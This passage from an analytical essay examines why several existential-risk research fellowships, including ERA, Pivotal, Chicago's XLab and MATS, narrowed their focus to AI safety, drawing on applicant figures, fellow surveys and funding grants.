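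Some fellows also moved from other risks to AI later in their careers. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* now highlights former fellows who work on risks from frontier AI (the most advanced systems). They include four of the 15 people whom CERI listed outside the AI streams in 2022: von Knebel, Hamza Chaudhry, Oscar Delaney and Carson Ezell. Chaudhry had studied how the world governs catastrophic biological risks and is now at the Future of Life Institute. Delaney went from DNA screening to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Ezell worked on the governance of space in 2022 and returned to ERA in 2024 to study AI agents. The page also includes three of the six AI fellows from 2022. ERA chose the names to illustrate careers in AI, so the page doesn't show how many of the others stayed in their original fields.

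These moves weaken ERA's argument, because they show that it did not need to exclude the other fields in order to supply people to AI safety. But they also strengthen it. If three out of four nuclear fellows were going to work on AI within two years, ERA could reasonably wonder why it should spend a summer training them in nuclear risk. The answer depends on whether that summer helped them in AI, and on whether people who wanted to study nuclear weapons would have applied to an AI-only programme.

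### Could beginners achieve more in AI?

ERA's strongest argument was that people early in their careers had an unusual chance to make a difference in AI organisations, and that this seemed harder in well-established fields such as nuclear risk and climate change. A new field has fewer senior people and fewer settled requirements for entry, while a beginner in nuclear policy competes with people who have spent decades in it.

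Both critics accepted much of this. Futerman thought it the best reason for the change, and said more plainly than ERA had that there were more jobs for talented juniors in AI safety and governance than in the parts of some other fields that deal with existential risk. Von Knebel agreed that AI openings had multiplied, but so had the number of people competing for them.

Futerman was unsure how much difference ERA had made to the AI fellows' careers. Many of them might have found those jobs without it, and Futerman knew of a few rejected applicants who had done something similar. Even when a fellow got a job because of ERA, the person who would otherwise have got it might have been only slightly worse. The fellows in some other streams had less background in existential risk, so a summer at ERA might have changed their careers more, though less predictably.

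Suppose that 80 of every 100 AI fellows find relevant work, but 65 would have found it without the fellowship. The fellowship has then added 15 people to the field. Suppose also that only 40 of every 100 climate fellows find relevant work, but just 10 would have found it otherwise. The fellowship has then added 30 people, twice as many as in AI, although a count of successful alumni would favour AI by two to one. These figures are invented, and the real ones could just as easily favour AI. If beginners cannot get jobs in a field at all, training more of them adds little, however open-minded they were at the start.

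Futerman concluded that the argument from jobs on balance supported the switch, but was far from sure. That seems about right, because the argument explains why ERA would want more AI places but is a weaker reason for having none in other fields. ERA named nuclear risk and climate change as the fields that were hard to enter, but its reply never explained why it had to drop biosecurity too.

### The reason ERA argued least

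Near the end of its answer, ERA gave one sentence to the importance of AI safety and the "timely opportunity" to influence the technology's development, both technically and through policy. Yet this reason is the most likely to justify dropping the other fields entirely, because an organisation that thinks one danger is much greater and more urgent than the rest can rationally put everything into it, even if its fellows in that field are easier to replace.

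The news in the summer of 2023 comes closest to answering von Knebel's question about what had changed. Claire Dennis, a 2023 fellow who had moved from climate policy into AI governance, recalled that there seemed to be breaking news every day of the fellowship, including a planned British summit on AI, a new industry body for the leading developers, and hearings in the US Senate. ERA had chosen its 2023 cohort before that summer. By the time it planned the next one, governments were looking for advice on AI, and the staff may have felt that the chance to provide it would not last.

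Von Knebel did not dispute this and called the wish to seize such opportunities understandable, having also made a rather radical change of focus over the previous 12 months. But von Knebel found it strange that an organisation once called the Existential Risk Alliance had dropped all the other existential risks, and asked whether a new theory of change would follow. ERA had said that its emphasis on AI did not diminish the importance of the other fields. It may still have considered them important, but beginners who wanted eight or ten weeks of paid research on nuclear risk had lost a place to apply.

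Both critics have since worked on AI themselves. Moritz von Knebel joined Coefficient Giving in May 2026 as chief of staff for its special projects on short timelines, the possibility that extremely powerful AI will arrive soon (Coefficient Giving, *Moritz von Knebel*). Gideon Futerman researches both AI and reflecting sunlight (AI Frontiers, *Gideon Futerman*). Their careers suggest that AI attracted people outside ERA's management too, but they don't refute the critics' objections, which were mostly about poor evidence.

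### What data would settle the rest?

ERA already had some of the data it needed to estimate what the fellowship added. In 2023 it interviewed 80 applicants and accepted 31, leaving 49 who had impressed the staff on paper but did not take part. It had scores for all of them. ERA could get a fair estimate by comparing what fellows who only just got in and applicants who only just missed out were doing two or three years later. One year would provide too few people, with about eight rejected interviewees per stream, so ERA would need to combine several cohorts. It would also need to record each person's age, work experience and career plans at the start, to address von Knebel's point about seniority.

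ERA's staff decided not to ask applicants what they would do that summer if they were rejected, because people might pretend to have worse alternatives in order to get a place. This was a sensible worry, but ERA could have asked after sending out its decisions. The staff recognised the drawback of not asking, noting that favouring people without other good options might increase the fellowship's counterfactual effect.

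ERA's introduction to its series of posts about the 2023 programme listed an impact evaluation among the topics. The last post, which contained the alumni stories, said only that ERA was conducting the evaluation internally and might publish it. The staff may therefore have had better evidence in 2024 than they cited, though it would then be odd that they offered six hand-picked stories instead.

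Better career data could show how many people each stream added to its field, but it would not settle how to weigh one extra AI researcher against one extra person working on pandemics. That depends on how dangerous each risk is and how much another researcher could do about it, and ERA did not attempt the comparison in its reply. The value of mixing fields would be easier to study. ERA could ask AI-only cohorts the same questions it asked in 2023 and see whether the score for research skills rose, as it should if the case for specialising is right, and whether the score for knowledge fell.

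### ERA's mission now

At the beginning of 2026 ERA still presented itself as concerned only with AI. It supported research in AI safety and governance and helped its alumni to "pivot into AI safety careers". It has since broadened a little. Its stated purpose is now to help ensure that the transition to advanced AI is safe, and it lists five focus areas: technical AI safety, AI governance, technical AI governance, AI security and biosecurity. The biosecurity work is mainly AIxBio, which covers biological risks that AI creates or increases. Three of ERA's 16 research managers work on AIxBio and the others on AI safety, governance and security.

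ERA no longer lists nuclear security or extreme climate change among its focus areas. It mentions them only in its history, as subjects that some of its more than 200 researchers once worked on. One of its AI governance managers, though, is a specialist in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons who used to work at the International Atomic Energy Agency.

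## Did the Swiss, Chicago and other initiatives take the same path?

Only the Swiss initiative took the same path as Cambridge. It cut its list of subjects to AI and biosecurity in 2024, then in 2025 limited biosecurity to the part that overlaps with AI. The Chicago fellowship covered two risks at first, four from its second summer, and only AI and nuclear weapons in 2026.

| Year | Switzerland (CHERI, later Pivotal) | Chicago (later XLab) |
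|---|---|---|
| 2021 | global catastrophic risks in general | not yet running |
| 2022 | global catastrophic risks in general | AI, biosecurity |
| 2023 | global catastrophic risks in general, preferably their governance | AI, biosecurity, nuclear, extreme climate change |
| 2024 | technical AI safety, AI governance, biosecurity | AI, natural and engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, "risk multipliers" such as migration caused by climate change |
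| 2025 | early in the year, as in 2024; from the summer, AI safety and governance, with biosecurity only as AIxBio | as in 2024 |
| 2026 | AI, including AIxBio; biodefence in a separate fellowship | AI, nuclear security, or both together |

### From Geneva to London

CHERI began with students at Swiss universities. In 2021 Naomi Nederlof, of the effective altruism group in Geneva, received $34,064 for a six-week summer programme for up to ten of these students, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021*. Ozzie Gooen, who assessed the application, was unsure how many promising students in Switzerland would not go to a competing programme such as SERI's. Gooen also noticed that researchers who became interested in the long-term future through the Geneva group usually left the city, largely because the organisations working on it were elsewhere.

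Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report in *July 2021* that competing programmes with no room left referred four more students to CHERI, and that the fund paid $11,094 to include them. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had cancelled its own summer programme that year, which probably made places scarce.

The following summer CHERI was also a partner in an AI-only fellowship, Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS). PIBBSS's *What can we learn from biological and social systems* invited researchers from subjects such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and linguistics to spend 10 to 12 weeks applying their knowledge to AI alignment. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $305,000 for it, nearly seven times what it had given for CHERI's first summer, but the sums are hard to compare because PIBBSS lasted about twice as long. By 2022 Switzerland, like Stanford,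 had an AI programme running alongside its general one, and the general one continued.

In 2023 CHERI held its fellowship in Geneva, where many UN agencies have offices. It had good contacts among policy organisations there, so it especially wanted fellows interested in how governments and international bodies could reduce global catastrophic risks. It did not restrict fellows to particular risks, so a project on nuclear treaties or extreme warming would have been eligible.

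In early 2024, a hiring notice on Tilman Räuker's EA Forum profile advertised research manager jobs in CHERI's "main research areas", which were now technical AI safety, AI governance, and biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Applications closed on 23 February. CHERI had therefore narrowed its subject before it changed its name or left Geneva.

That spring, CHERI renamed itself Pivotal Research because, it said, its work was no longer confined to Switzerland. It also announced that its fourth fellowship would take place in London. The main reason it gave for moving the fellowship was that few people in Switzerland worked on catastrophic risk, though the organisation itself did not move. After several summers, the staff had concluded that a fellowship was a poor way to build a local community, because the fellows left when it ended. Gooen had noticed much the same problem in 2021.

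Pivotal did not explain why it had dropped nuclear and climate risk. It wrote only that fellows would work on reducing global catastrophic risk with a focus on "emerging technologies". That phrase covers AI and genetic engineering but hardly fits climate change or nuclear weapons, which are eighty years old. ERA had used almost the same words when it announced its own change a few weeks earlier.

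A commenter asked whether the move would make the fellowship too much like ERA and MATS, and less valuable than one in mainland Europe, where there were few. Pivotal largely agreed about the drawbacks, but thought fellows would gain more from being among other researchers. The fellowship moved into the offices of the London Initiative for Safe AI, which it shared with the MATS extension programme and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. As the commenter had feared, within about a year Pivotal, ERA and MATS were all offering research placements in AI safety in London or Cambridge, and Geneva had lost a fellowship that made use of its international organisations.

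### Biosecurity shrinks to AIxBio

Pivotal Research's call for early 2025 still listed biosecurity as one of three subjects, although it now promised fellows a network in "the AI safety research community". For the summer, "AI-Bio" replaced biosecurity. *Applications Open* (Häberli and Tilman, 2025) listed the other tracks as technical AI safety, AI governance and policy, and technical AI governance. Applicants could still propose to study how a language model might help a terrorist make a pathogen, but those who wanted to study masks or ventilation no longer had an obvious place.

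In the same call, Pivotal changed how fellows found a research subject. In 2024 applicants had submitted their own research proposals, and Pivotal helped those it accepted find a mentor. From the summer of 2025 they applied to particular mentors, who had already set out their research directions. Häberli and Räuker wanted better-defined projects, and recommended ERA to people who preferred to be matched with a mentor after applying. Pivotal, like MATS, now largely settled its research subjects when it recruited mentors.

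By its first cohort of 2026, Pivotal Research was advertising its programme simply as AI safety research. *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* listed AIxBio as one of four tracks and included a mentor from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. In its call for the summer cohort, Pivotal began by claiming that AI might be the most consequential technology humanity builds, and asked for people "serious about contributing to AI going well".

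*Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) reports 129 alumni from seven cohorts. It lists nine places where former fellows went to work or train, including the UK's AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind, and all nine work on AI. Yet three of the seven cohorts were open to any global catastrophic risk, and two more to biosecurity in general. Like ERA's alumni stories, the list doesn't show how many fellows stayed in other fields.

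Competition for places had also become much fiercer. In 2026 Pivotal put its usual acceptance rate at around 3 per cent and expected about 25 fellows, which implies some 800 applications, ten times as many as CHERI received in 2022. This rise may not be due to the concentration on AI, since the fellowship had also moved to a much larger city and become better known, and public interest in AI had grown enormously. CERI, which covered every risk, had also attracted hundreds of applicants in 2022.

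The Swiss programme therefore changed more gradually than Cambridge's and never entirely dropped biosecurity. In August 2026 Pivotal added a separate fellowship on biodefence, but it has not brought back nuclear or climate risk.

### Chicago goes its own way

The Chicago School of Existential Risk began by covering fewer risks than the other fellowships. It offered students 12 weeks of research on AI, biosecurity or policy for either. In its first summer, 2022, the organiser advertised only within the university. About two thirds of the fellows were new to effective altruism or existential risk, a very different intake from CERI's.

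The organiser surveyed the fellows and found that those who had not known about existential risk came to think work on it far more important and felt much more familiar with it. Many who had not previously intended to work on it now did. The organiser gave no figures for these changes. Newcomers' views could change the most because they started out knowing little, and fellows may have been unusually keen on the subject just after spending a paid summer on it. Their intentions at the end of August also don't show whether they later took jobs in the field. Even so, the result fits CHERI's reasons for choosing some newcomers.

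In 2023 the fellowship lasted ten weeks and accepted students from any university who could legally work in the US. It added nuclear risk and extreme climate change, but XLab promised in *Applications open! UChicago Existential Risk Laboratory’s 2023 Summer Research Fellowship* that at least half of the 10 to 20 places would go to AI safety and governance. Chicago was therefore favouring AI while the Cambridge fellowship still gave it two of six streams.

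By then the fellowship belonged to XLab. Its founding director, Daniel Holz, is a physicist who studies black holes and gravitational waves. He also chairs the board that helps set the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself (the University of Chicago's *Daniel Holz*). XLab wanted to make existential risk an academic subject as well as train people for jobs. In 2023 it had a postdoctoral fellowship and undergraduate courses, and hoped eventually to offer a minor (the Future of Life Institute's *The University of Chicago*, 2023).

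In 2024 XLab demoted climate change, mentioning it only as a cause of migration. Migration was one of several "risk multipliers", along with war between states and vulnerable infrastructure. The 2025 call used the same wording.

In 2026, the call no longer included pathogens or climate. *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* invited projects on AI safety and security, nuclear security, or "the confluence of these issues". That same year, MATS, ERA and Pivotal were all expanding their work on biosecurity. The call gave reasons for paying attention to AI and nuclear weapons but none for dropping biosecurity.

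XLab made a case for AI similar to ERA's, arguing that the field was young and its literature shallow, so a dedicated beginner could reach the limits of existing knowledge within months. ERA had thought nuclear risk a hard field for beginners to enter, but XLab argued that they could find important questions there because specialists in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons had neglected what happens after an explosion, including nuclear winter and civil defence, and had relied too much on Cold War assumptions.

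These positions are compatible, because XLab was writing about research questions and ERA mostly about careers. A student might well find an unanswered question about nuclear winter but nobody to fund a second year of work on it.

XLab's staff may matter more to the choice of subjects than either argument. Besides Holz, XLab has a nuclear programme, which has organised a meeting of Nobel laureates on preventing nuclear war. In 2026 the University of Chicago advertised for someone to lead that programme (*XLab Nuclear Program Lead*). An organisation with permanent nuclear staff can easily supervise nuclear projects. Pivotal's 2024 fellowship, by contrast, was led by two co-directors, one of whom, Räuker, had managed technical AI safety at ERA.

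The fellowship also now expects more of its applicants. It once mostly took people who had never considered existential risk, and in 2023 it welcomed students with any level of previous exposure to the subject. For 2026 it sought people with a demonstrated commitment to a career in AI safety or nuclear security and real familiarity with the field. It expected those doing technical projects to have completed ARENA, a training course in AI safety engineering, or something similar. Fellows still choose their own questions and lead their own projects, and receive a $10,000 stipend plus housing and meals.

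XLab as a whole still covers more than its fellowship. It teaches an undergraduate class called "Are we doomed?", supports student research year-round and plans a degree programme, according to Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026). More than 100 students have taken part in the summer programme, with projects on subjects such as deterring Iran, monitoring sewage for signs of a pandemic, and deception by AI agents.

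Holz told the magazine that worries about AI usually involve "AI plus something else", such as the command of nuclear weapons, which helps to explain why XLab encourages projects that combine AI with nuclear security. Holz also said that students dislike being told to pick a single threat. This is less persuasive as a claim about students in general, because those who dislike specialising are more likely to join a laboratory that covers several risks. Some XLab students do want to specialise. Jo Jiao, a mathematics and philosophy student, helped to start an undergraduate group within the laboratory that deals only with AI safety.

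### Where could the other applicants go?

In 2024, ERA suggested trying Chicago, and a commenter added Switzerland, but these suggestions were of limited use to anyone interested in nuclear or climate risk. The Swiss suggestion was already out of date, because CHERI had announced the previous month which three fields it would still cover.

Chicago still covered nuclear weapons and, to some extent, climate. But its 2023 and 2026 calls required applicants to have permission to work in the US, and in 2026 it could not sponsor visas. If the same rule applied in 2024, a British student who wanted to study nuclear war could not have followed ERA's advice. Since 2026, an American who wants to study pandemics or extreme warming has not been able to follow it either.

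In 2025 Cambridge's CSER added another, slower route by launching a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience. Its first class had about 30 students from 14 countries, almost as many as in ERA's last mixed cohort. Physics Today reported that the students were going into finance, the civil service, think tanks and other work. But a master's degree is a much bigger commitment than a summer fellowship, and the fellowships paid people to find out whether the work suited them.

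### How many became AI programmes?

Four initiatives began by covering more than one risk. Cambridge and the Swiss initiative turned their fellowships into AI programmes, though both have since added some biosecurity. Chicago's fellowship also narrowed, but half of what it still covers is nuclear risk. Stanford's kept all four of its fields. MATS and PIBBSS dealt with AI from the beginning.

Only two of the four initiatives narrowed to AI, which is weak evidence for a general rule, and those two were connected. Räuker worked for ERA in 2023 and was running Pivotal by the spring of 2024, and both programmes recruited through the EA Forum and had money from Open Philanthropy. The other two, which continued to cover several risks, are inside American universities, under professors whose own research is not about AI. ERA and Pivotal had either left a university or never belonged to one, and their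 staff could change the subject without consulting a faculty.

| Programme | Began | First fields | Change | Fields in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERI | 2020 | AI, biosecurity, nuclear, climate | fields unchanged; fellowship only for Stanford students by 2025 | AI, biosecurity, nuclear, climate |
| MATS | 2021 | AI alignment | spun out of SERI in 2023; never covered the other risks under SERI | AI safety, biosecurity |
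| CERI's fellowship, now ERA | 2021 | AI, biosecurity, nuclear, climate, miscellaneous | spun out in 2022; narrowed to AI in 2024 | AI safety, biosecurity (mainly AIxBio) |
| CHERI, now Pivotal | 2021 | global catastrophic risks in general | narrowed to AI and biosecurity in 2024, then to AI and AIxBio in 2025 | AI safety, AIxBio, biodefence |
| Chicago's fellowship, now part of XLab | 2022 | AI, biosecurity | widened in 2023; narrowed to AI and nuclear in 2026 | AI safety, nuclear security |

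## Were applicants and fellows already choosing AI?

In a joint 2022 survey, SERI, CHERI and CERI fellows already considered AI the greatest danger, but more than half of the applications ERA received in 2023 were for other subjects. A lack of interest in the other risks therefore doesn't seem enough to explain the programmes' move to AI safety.

### What the 2022 fellows believed

Organisers from the three programmes asked the fellows a common set of questions at the beginning, middle and end of the summer. Of the 78 fellows, 68 answered at least once, 50 completed the last round and only 20 completed all three.

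In the first and last rounds, the fellows ranked the greatest existential risks. AI came first by a wide margin both times, and climate change lost ground over the summer. The fellows could list any risks, so the analyst had to sort the answers. One method counted only first choices, and the other gave one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on. Both methods showed the same pattern, though it was weaker under the second.

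Many fellows were also considering a career in AI before they started. When asked about their plans in the first round, they most often mentioned research of some kind, technical AI alignment, and building the effective altruism or existential-risk community. Only alignment was tied to a single risk. The organisers did not repeat the question at the end, so it is unclear whether alignment became more popular.

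Still, people can think AI is the greatest danger without wanting to work on it. A biologist might fear AI more than any pandemic but expect to be far more useful in biosecurity. Only six of the 21 fellows on CERI's list of talks were in the AI streams. Most CERI fellows also said that more than half of their project idea was their own, while nearly all SERI fellows said that less than half was. So CERI fellows, at least, seem to have worked on other risks largely because they wanted to.

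### Already committed

The organisers also asked the fellows how likely they were to spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average answer was about 0.8 at the start and did not measurably rise.

This may be partly a ceiling effect. A fellow who starts at 0.95 can rise by only 0.05 but can fall much further, so if most fellows start near the top, the average can barely increase even when the summer strengthens their resolve. But an average of 0.8 leaves some room to rise. CHERI's fellows started lower than the others, so they had more room, and their answers changed more, though in both directions. One had the largest increase in the survey, and four had large drops.

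The question also covered all existential risks together, so a fellow who arrived planning to work on nuclear policy and left planning to work on AI safety could have answered 0.8 both times. The answers are evidence that the fellowships did not make people much more committed to working on existential risk, but they do not measure how many people changed fields.

The organisers also asked what the fellows would have done without a place. The most likely alternatives were an internship unrelated to existential risk or effective altruism, independent research or study, nothing related to their careers, and a job in effective altruism that did not deal with existential risk. Few therefore seem to have been choosing between two existential-risk programmes. The same was true at MATS the following year. Rocket and colleagues quote one scholar who would have continued a doctorate in pure mathematics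 and another who would have helped with research to make AI more capable, so neither was giving up a summer of work on pandemics or nuclear war.

The 2022 fellows most valued meeting people, learning to do research and becoming stronger candidates for academic jobs. They rated their gain in research skills at 5.7 on average, on a scale where 5 meant the gain they would expect from an academic internship of the same length. Contacts may have mattered more. Fellows who spent at least part of the summer in person finished it with about ten people they would ask for a career favour, compared with four for fully remote fellows. If most of those contacts were interested in AI, a fellow working on nuclear risk might drift towards AI by hearing about more openings there, without anyone arguing for it.

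### Persuasion or selection?

The survey can't show whether the programmes turned people towards AI, partly because fewer than a third of the fellows can be compared before and after. Many stopped answering the survey, and some answers couldn't be matched between rounds. To stay anonymous, fellows identified themselves in each round with a code made from personal details. Two pairs of fellows produced the same code, and the analyst had to discard their answers. Of the 50 people who completed the last round, the analyst could match 29 to answers from the middle of the summer and only 25 to answers from the start.

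Climate's ranking could have fallen without anyone changing their mind, if climate fellows were more likely than others to stop filling in forms. Nobody can check this, because the organisers asked about fellows' programme, field and gender only in the last round. They had good reason to be careful, since those three facts were often enough to identify someone in a small cohort.

Even with a full set of answers, the survey would have covered only people who had already heard about the fellowship, decided to apply and been accepted. Given where SERI and CERI advertised and how CERI scored its applicants, their fellows would have been committed, and many would have been worried about AI, even if the summer programmes had changed nobody's mind.

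The Swiss results fit this explanation, since CHERI had chosen some newcomers on purpose. Naomi Nederlof, CHERI's founder, said that most applicants new to existential-risk research had come through Swiss university newsletters. So the organisers could get a less committed cohort by changing where they advertised and whom they chose. To separate persuasion from selection, they would have had to survey rejected applicants too, before and after the summer.

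### What people applied for in 2023

ERA's figures are better evidence of what people wanted, because they include everyone who applied and not only those whom the staff chose. ERA published the number of applications to each of its six streams:

| Stream | Applications | Share | Applications per place, at 3.5 places per stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance | 167 | 27% | 48 |
| Technical AI safety | 127 | 20% | 36 |
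| Climate change | 100 | 16% | 29 |
| Biosecurity | 96 | 15% | 27 |
| Misc & meta | 86 | 14% | 25 |
| Nuclear security | 51 | 8% | 15 |

The two AI streams received 294 of these 627 applications (47 per cent), and the other four received 333 (53 per cent). ERA gave the total as 631, four more than its own figures add up to, but the difference barely affects the shares.

These figures count applications, and some of ERA's 556 applicants applied to more than one stream. If all the extra applications came from people who applied to both AI streams, about 39 per cent of applicants wanted a place in AI. If nobody applied to both, about 53 per cent did. Even at the higher figure, nearly half of the applicants did not apply to work on AI, in a year when ChatGPT was already famous.

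Applicants probably also put some effort into their applications, which suggests more than a passing interest in their chosen subject. ERA asked people to spend no more than two hours on the form, but 17 successful applicants who answered a later survey reported spending 6.8 hours on average, and one reported spending 20.

The figures may still be a poor guide to interest among young people generally. ERA offered four streams outside AI, so it attracted people who wanted them, while anyone set on technical AI safety could apply to MATS, which had 461 applicants that summer. Adding those to ERA's AI applications would raise AI's share across the two programmes to 69 per cent. However, some people may have applied to both, and the total leaves out programmes in other fields. But most of ERA's applicants heard about it through personal connections or effective altruism, where concern about AI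 was common. Advertising in departments of public health or international relations might have attracted a very different mix of applicants.

ERA first planned to take three or four fellows in every stream regardless of demand, which would have given AI a third of the places and made AI governance about three times as competitive as nuclear security. In the end the staff divided the places by their own judgement of quality instead. By Gideon Futerman's count, five of the 31 fellows were in the climate stream, so 5 per cent of climate applications succeeded, the same rate as for the whole programme. ERA therefore doesn't seem to have found its climate applicants unusually weak, unless the staff lowered the standard to keep the streams balanced.

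### The later rush to AI

Applications to MATS have since grown enormously. The figures for its first two cohorts here come from Rocket and colleagues and from Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, and the rest from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

| Year | Summer cohort | Following winter cohort |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 461 | 429 |
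| 2024 | 1,184 | 878 |
| 2025 | 1,454 | 1,296 |
| 2026 | 2,210 | replaced by an autumn cohort |

Applications rose nearly fivefold in three years if we compare only summer cohorts, which attract more people than winter ones. But the jump came with the summer 2024 cohort, probably too late to have influenced ERA's and CHERI's decisions to narrow their programmes, which they were making in the winter of 2023–24.

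Some of the growth may also have little to do with changing interests. Ryan Kidd said in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that MATS had doubled in size every year. A larger programme is better known and has more places to offer. Some people also apply more than once, so adding the cohorts together would count them repeatedly. The application changed in 2026, when a general form screened by a language model replaced the mentors' demanding tasks as the first step. According to MATS (2026), about 600 people in its main, experimental track got as far as applying to individual mentors, and the programme as a whole made about 120 offers.

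Between the summer of 2024 and the winter of 2025–26, the share of MATS applicants with doctoral-level education rose from 20 to 28 per cent, while the share whose highest level was a bachelor's degree fell from 44 to 35 per cent. MATS's commentary describes the opposite trend, towards applicants with fewer formal qualifications. For doctorates, that is true only in the latest cohort, where the share is 8 per cent, but the education levels listed for that cohort cover only three quarters of applicants. The growth in applicants with doctorates suggests that the extra applicants were more likely to be researchers moving into AI safety from other work than students who had been deciding between AI and nuclear policy.

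MATS's numbers cannot show that people had lost interest in other risks, because it offered no other risk to work on until 2026. Interest in biosecurity could have grown at the same time. The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative, a part-time programme for professionals that is very different from a summer fellowship, chose 25 fellows for 2026 from more than 270 applicants, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2025).

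The fellowships that covered several risks were not short of applicants. CERI accepted about one applicant in 27 in 2022, while MATS, an AI safety programme, made an offer to about one in 18 in 2026. ERA plans to take 30 to 35 fellows in winter 2027, with 8 to 12 in each of three AI streams, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It chose about as many in 2023, when it covered every risk and could still fill its places with good applicants.

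### How far did applicants decide the subject?

MATS sometimes went against its applicants' preferences. In the winter of 2023–24, 44 per cent of its scholars' research was on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. MATS planned to cut this to 35 per cent the following summer, although interpretability was still the most popular subject among applicants.

Akash, a commenter on the winter retrospective who worked in AI policy, wanted MATS to take many more people interested in governance. Akash argued that the scholars' interests reflected MATS's own choice of scholars and mentors. MATS replied that it was short of governance mentors. It said it had approached 25 researchers in AI governance, policy and national security for its next two programmes, and seven more had expressed interest. Kidd said in 2026 that a committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers and leaders,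 who assess prospective mentors, had the most influence on the choice of tracks. In both accounts, applicants' preferences mattered less than the supply of mentors and the judgement of people already in the field.

ERA depended more on what its applicants wanted, because its fellows proposed their own topics. If it had divided its 31 places in 2023 in proportion to applications, AI would have received 14 or 15, climate and biosecurity about five each, the miscellaneous stream four, and nuclear security two or three. ERA might reasonably have decided that two or three nuclear fellows did not justify a manager and separate mentors. But climate received 100 applications, compared with 127 for technical AI safety, and biosecurity received almost as many as climate.

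Applicants' preferences can therefore explain why AI took up about half of the Cambridge fellowship, and perhaps why its smallest stream closed, but not why ERA stopped accepting the other half of its fellows. ERA did not mention applicants' preferences when it defended the decision in 2024.

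## How far did funding and job openings decide the change?

Open Philanthropy funded SERI, MATS, CERI, ERA, CHERI and XLab, so a change in its priorities could have affected all of them. But its grants give little sign that it forced anyone to narrow their focus. It gave ERA almost exactly the same sum for a fellowship on AI as for one on all existential risks, and it kept funding mixed fellowships elsewhere. Organisers may still have guessed which way its interests were moving. The job market was a better reason to choose AI, because a newcomer could probably move from a summer of research to a paid job sooner in AI than in the other fields.

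### The grants

Open Philanthropy published a short note on each grant, stating its purpose and which budget paid for it. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, lists the same grants with their award dates. SERI's largest grant was $1.5 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the funder's note, *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. Luby and Edwards planned to spend it on student fellowships, research, career development, a speaker series and support for faculty.

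The table gives amounts to the nearest thousand dollars and uses the revised figure where the funder later changed a grant.

| Award | Programme | Amount | Stated purpose | Budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2021 | SERI | $1,500,000 | student education on global catastrophic risks | catastrophic risks | Longterm Wiki |
| May 2021 | SERI fellowship | $210,000 | stipends | catastrophic risks | Good Ventures |
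| Nov 2021 | MATS, trial | $195,000 | research on AI alignment | AI risk | Open Philanthropy |
| Mar 2022 | CERI | $510,000 | student research on existential risk | catastrophic risks | Longterm Wiki |
| Apr 2022 | MATS, second cohort | $1,008,000 | training and research in AI alignment | AI risk | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2022 | SERI fellowship | $400,000 | matching students with mentors in existential risk | catastrophic risks | Open Philanthropy |
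| Nov 2022 | MATS, third cohort (BERI's share) | $2,047,000 | training and research in AI alignment | AI risk | Open Philanthropy |
| Jan 2023 | ERA | $823,000 | student research on existential risks | community growth | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2023 | CHERI | $287,000 | student research on global catastrophic risks | community growth | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2023 | XLab | $285,000 | fellowship on reducing existential risks | community growth | Open Philanthropy |
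| Nov 2023 | MATS, winter 2023–24 | $3,374,000 | AI alignment, interpretability and governance | AI risk | Open Philanthropy |
| Jan or Apr 2024 | ERA | $768,000 | fellowship on risks from advanced AI | capacity building | Longterm Wiki |
| Mar 2024 | Pivotal (formerly CHERI) | $396,000 | student research on global catastrophic risks | community growth | Good Ventures |
| June 2024 | XLab | $302,000 | fellowship on reducing existential risks | capacity building | Open Philanthropy |
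| June 2024 | MATS, sixth and seventh cohorts | $3,382,000 | AI alignment, interpretability and governance | capacity building | Open Philanthropy |
| Nov 2024 | Pivotal | £686,000 (about $866,000) | student research on global catastrophic risks | capacity building | Good Ventures |
| 2025 | MATS, winter 2024–25 | $2,322,000 | research expenses | capacity building | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | XLab | $381,000 | research on "AI and other existential risk areas" | capacity building | Good Ventures |
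| 2025 | ERA | $2,344,000 | two AI fellowships and a conference | capacity building | Open Philanthropy |

The budget names are a poor guide to what a programme worked on. Open Philanthropy used "community growth" and later "capacity building" for the work of one team, which it had once called Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism). MATS dealt only with AI throughout these years, but its funding moved between budgets. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0* shows that Open Philanthropy moved it from the AI budget to community growth in June 2023, for its fourth cohort. Open Philanthropy moved it back to the AI budget that November and into capacity building the following year.

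Funding for MATS grew about seventeenfold between the awards of November 2021 and November 2023. The 2023 award combined $2.64 million for BERI with $733,000 that Open Philanthropy gave to AI Safety Support. The June 2024 award was only slightly larger but covered two cohorts. Including a later grant for research expenses, the average was about $2.9 million a cohort.

The mixed fellowships received much less, though they were also smaller. SERI's $210,000 for 2021 would have paid for 28 stipends at the $7,500 it offered in 2020 and 2022. The funder nearly doubled that grant in June 2022, when MATS was already running its second cohort, so its early enthusiasm for MATS didn't lead it to cut funding for SERI's general fellowship. SERI also received $630,000 for general support, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative General Support*.

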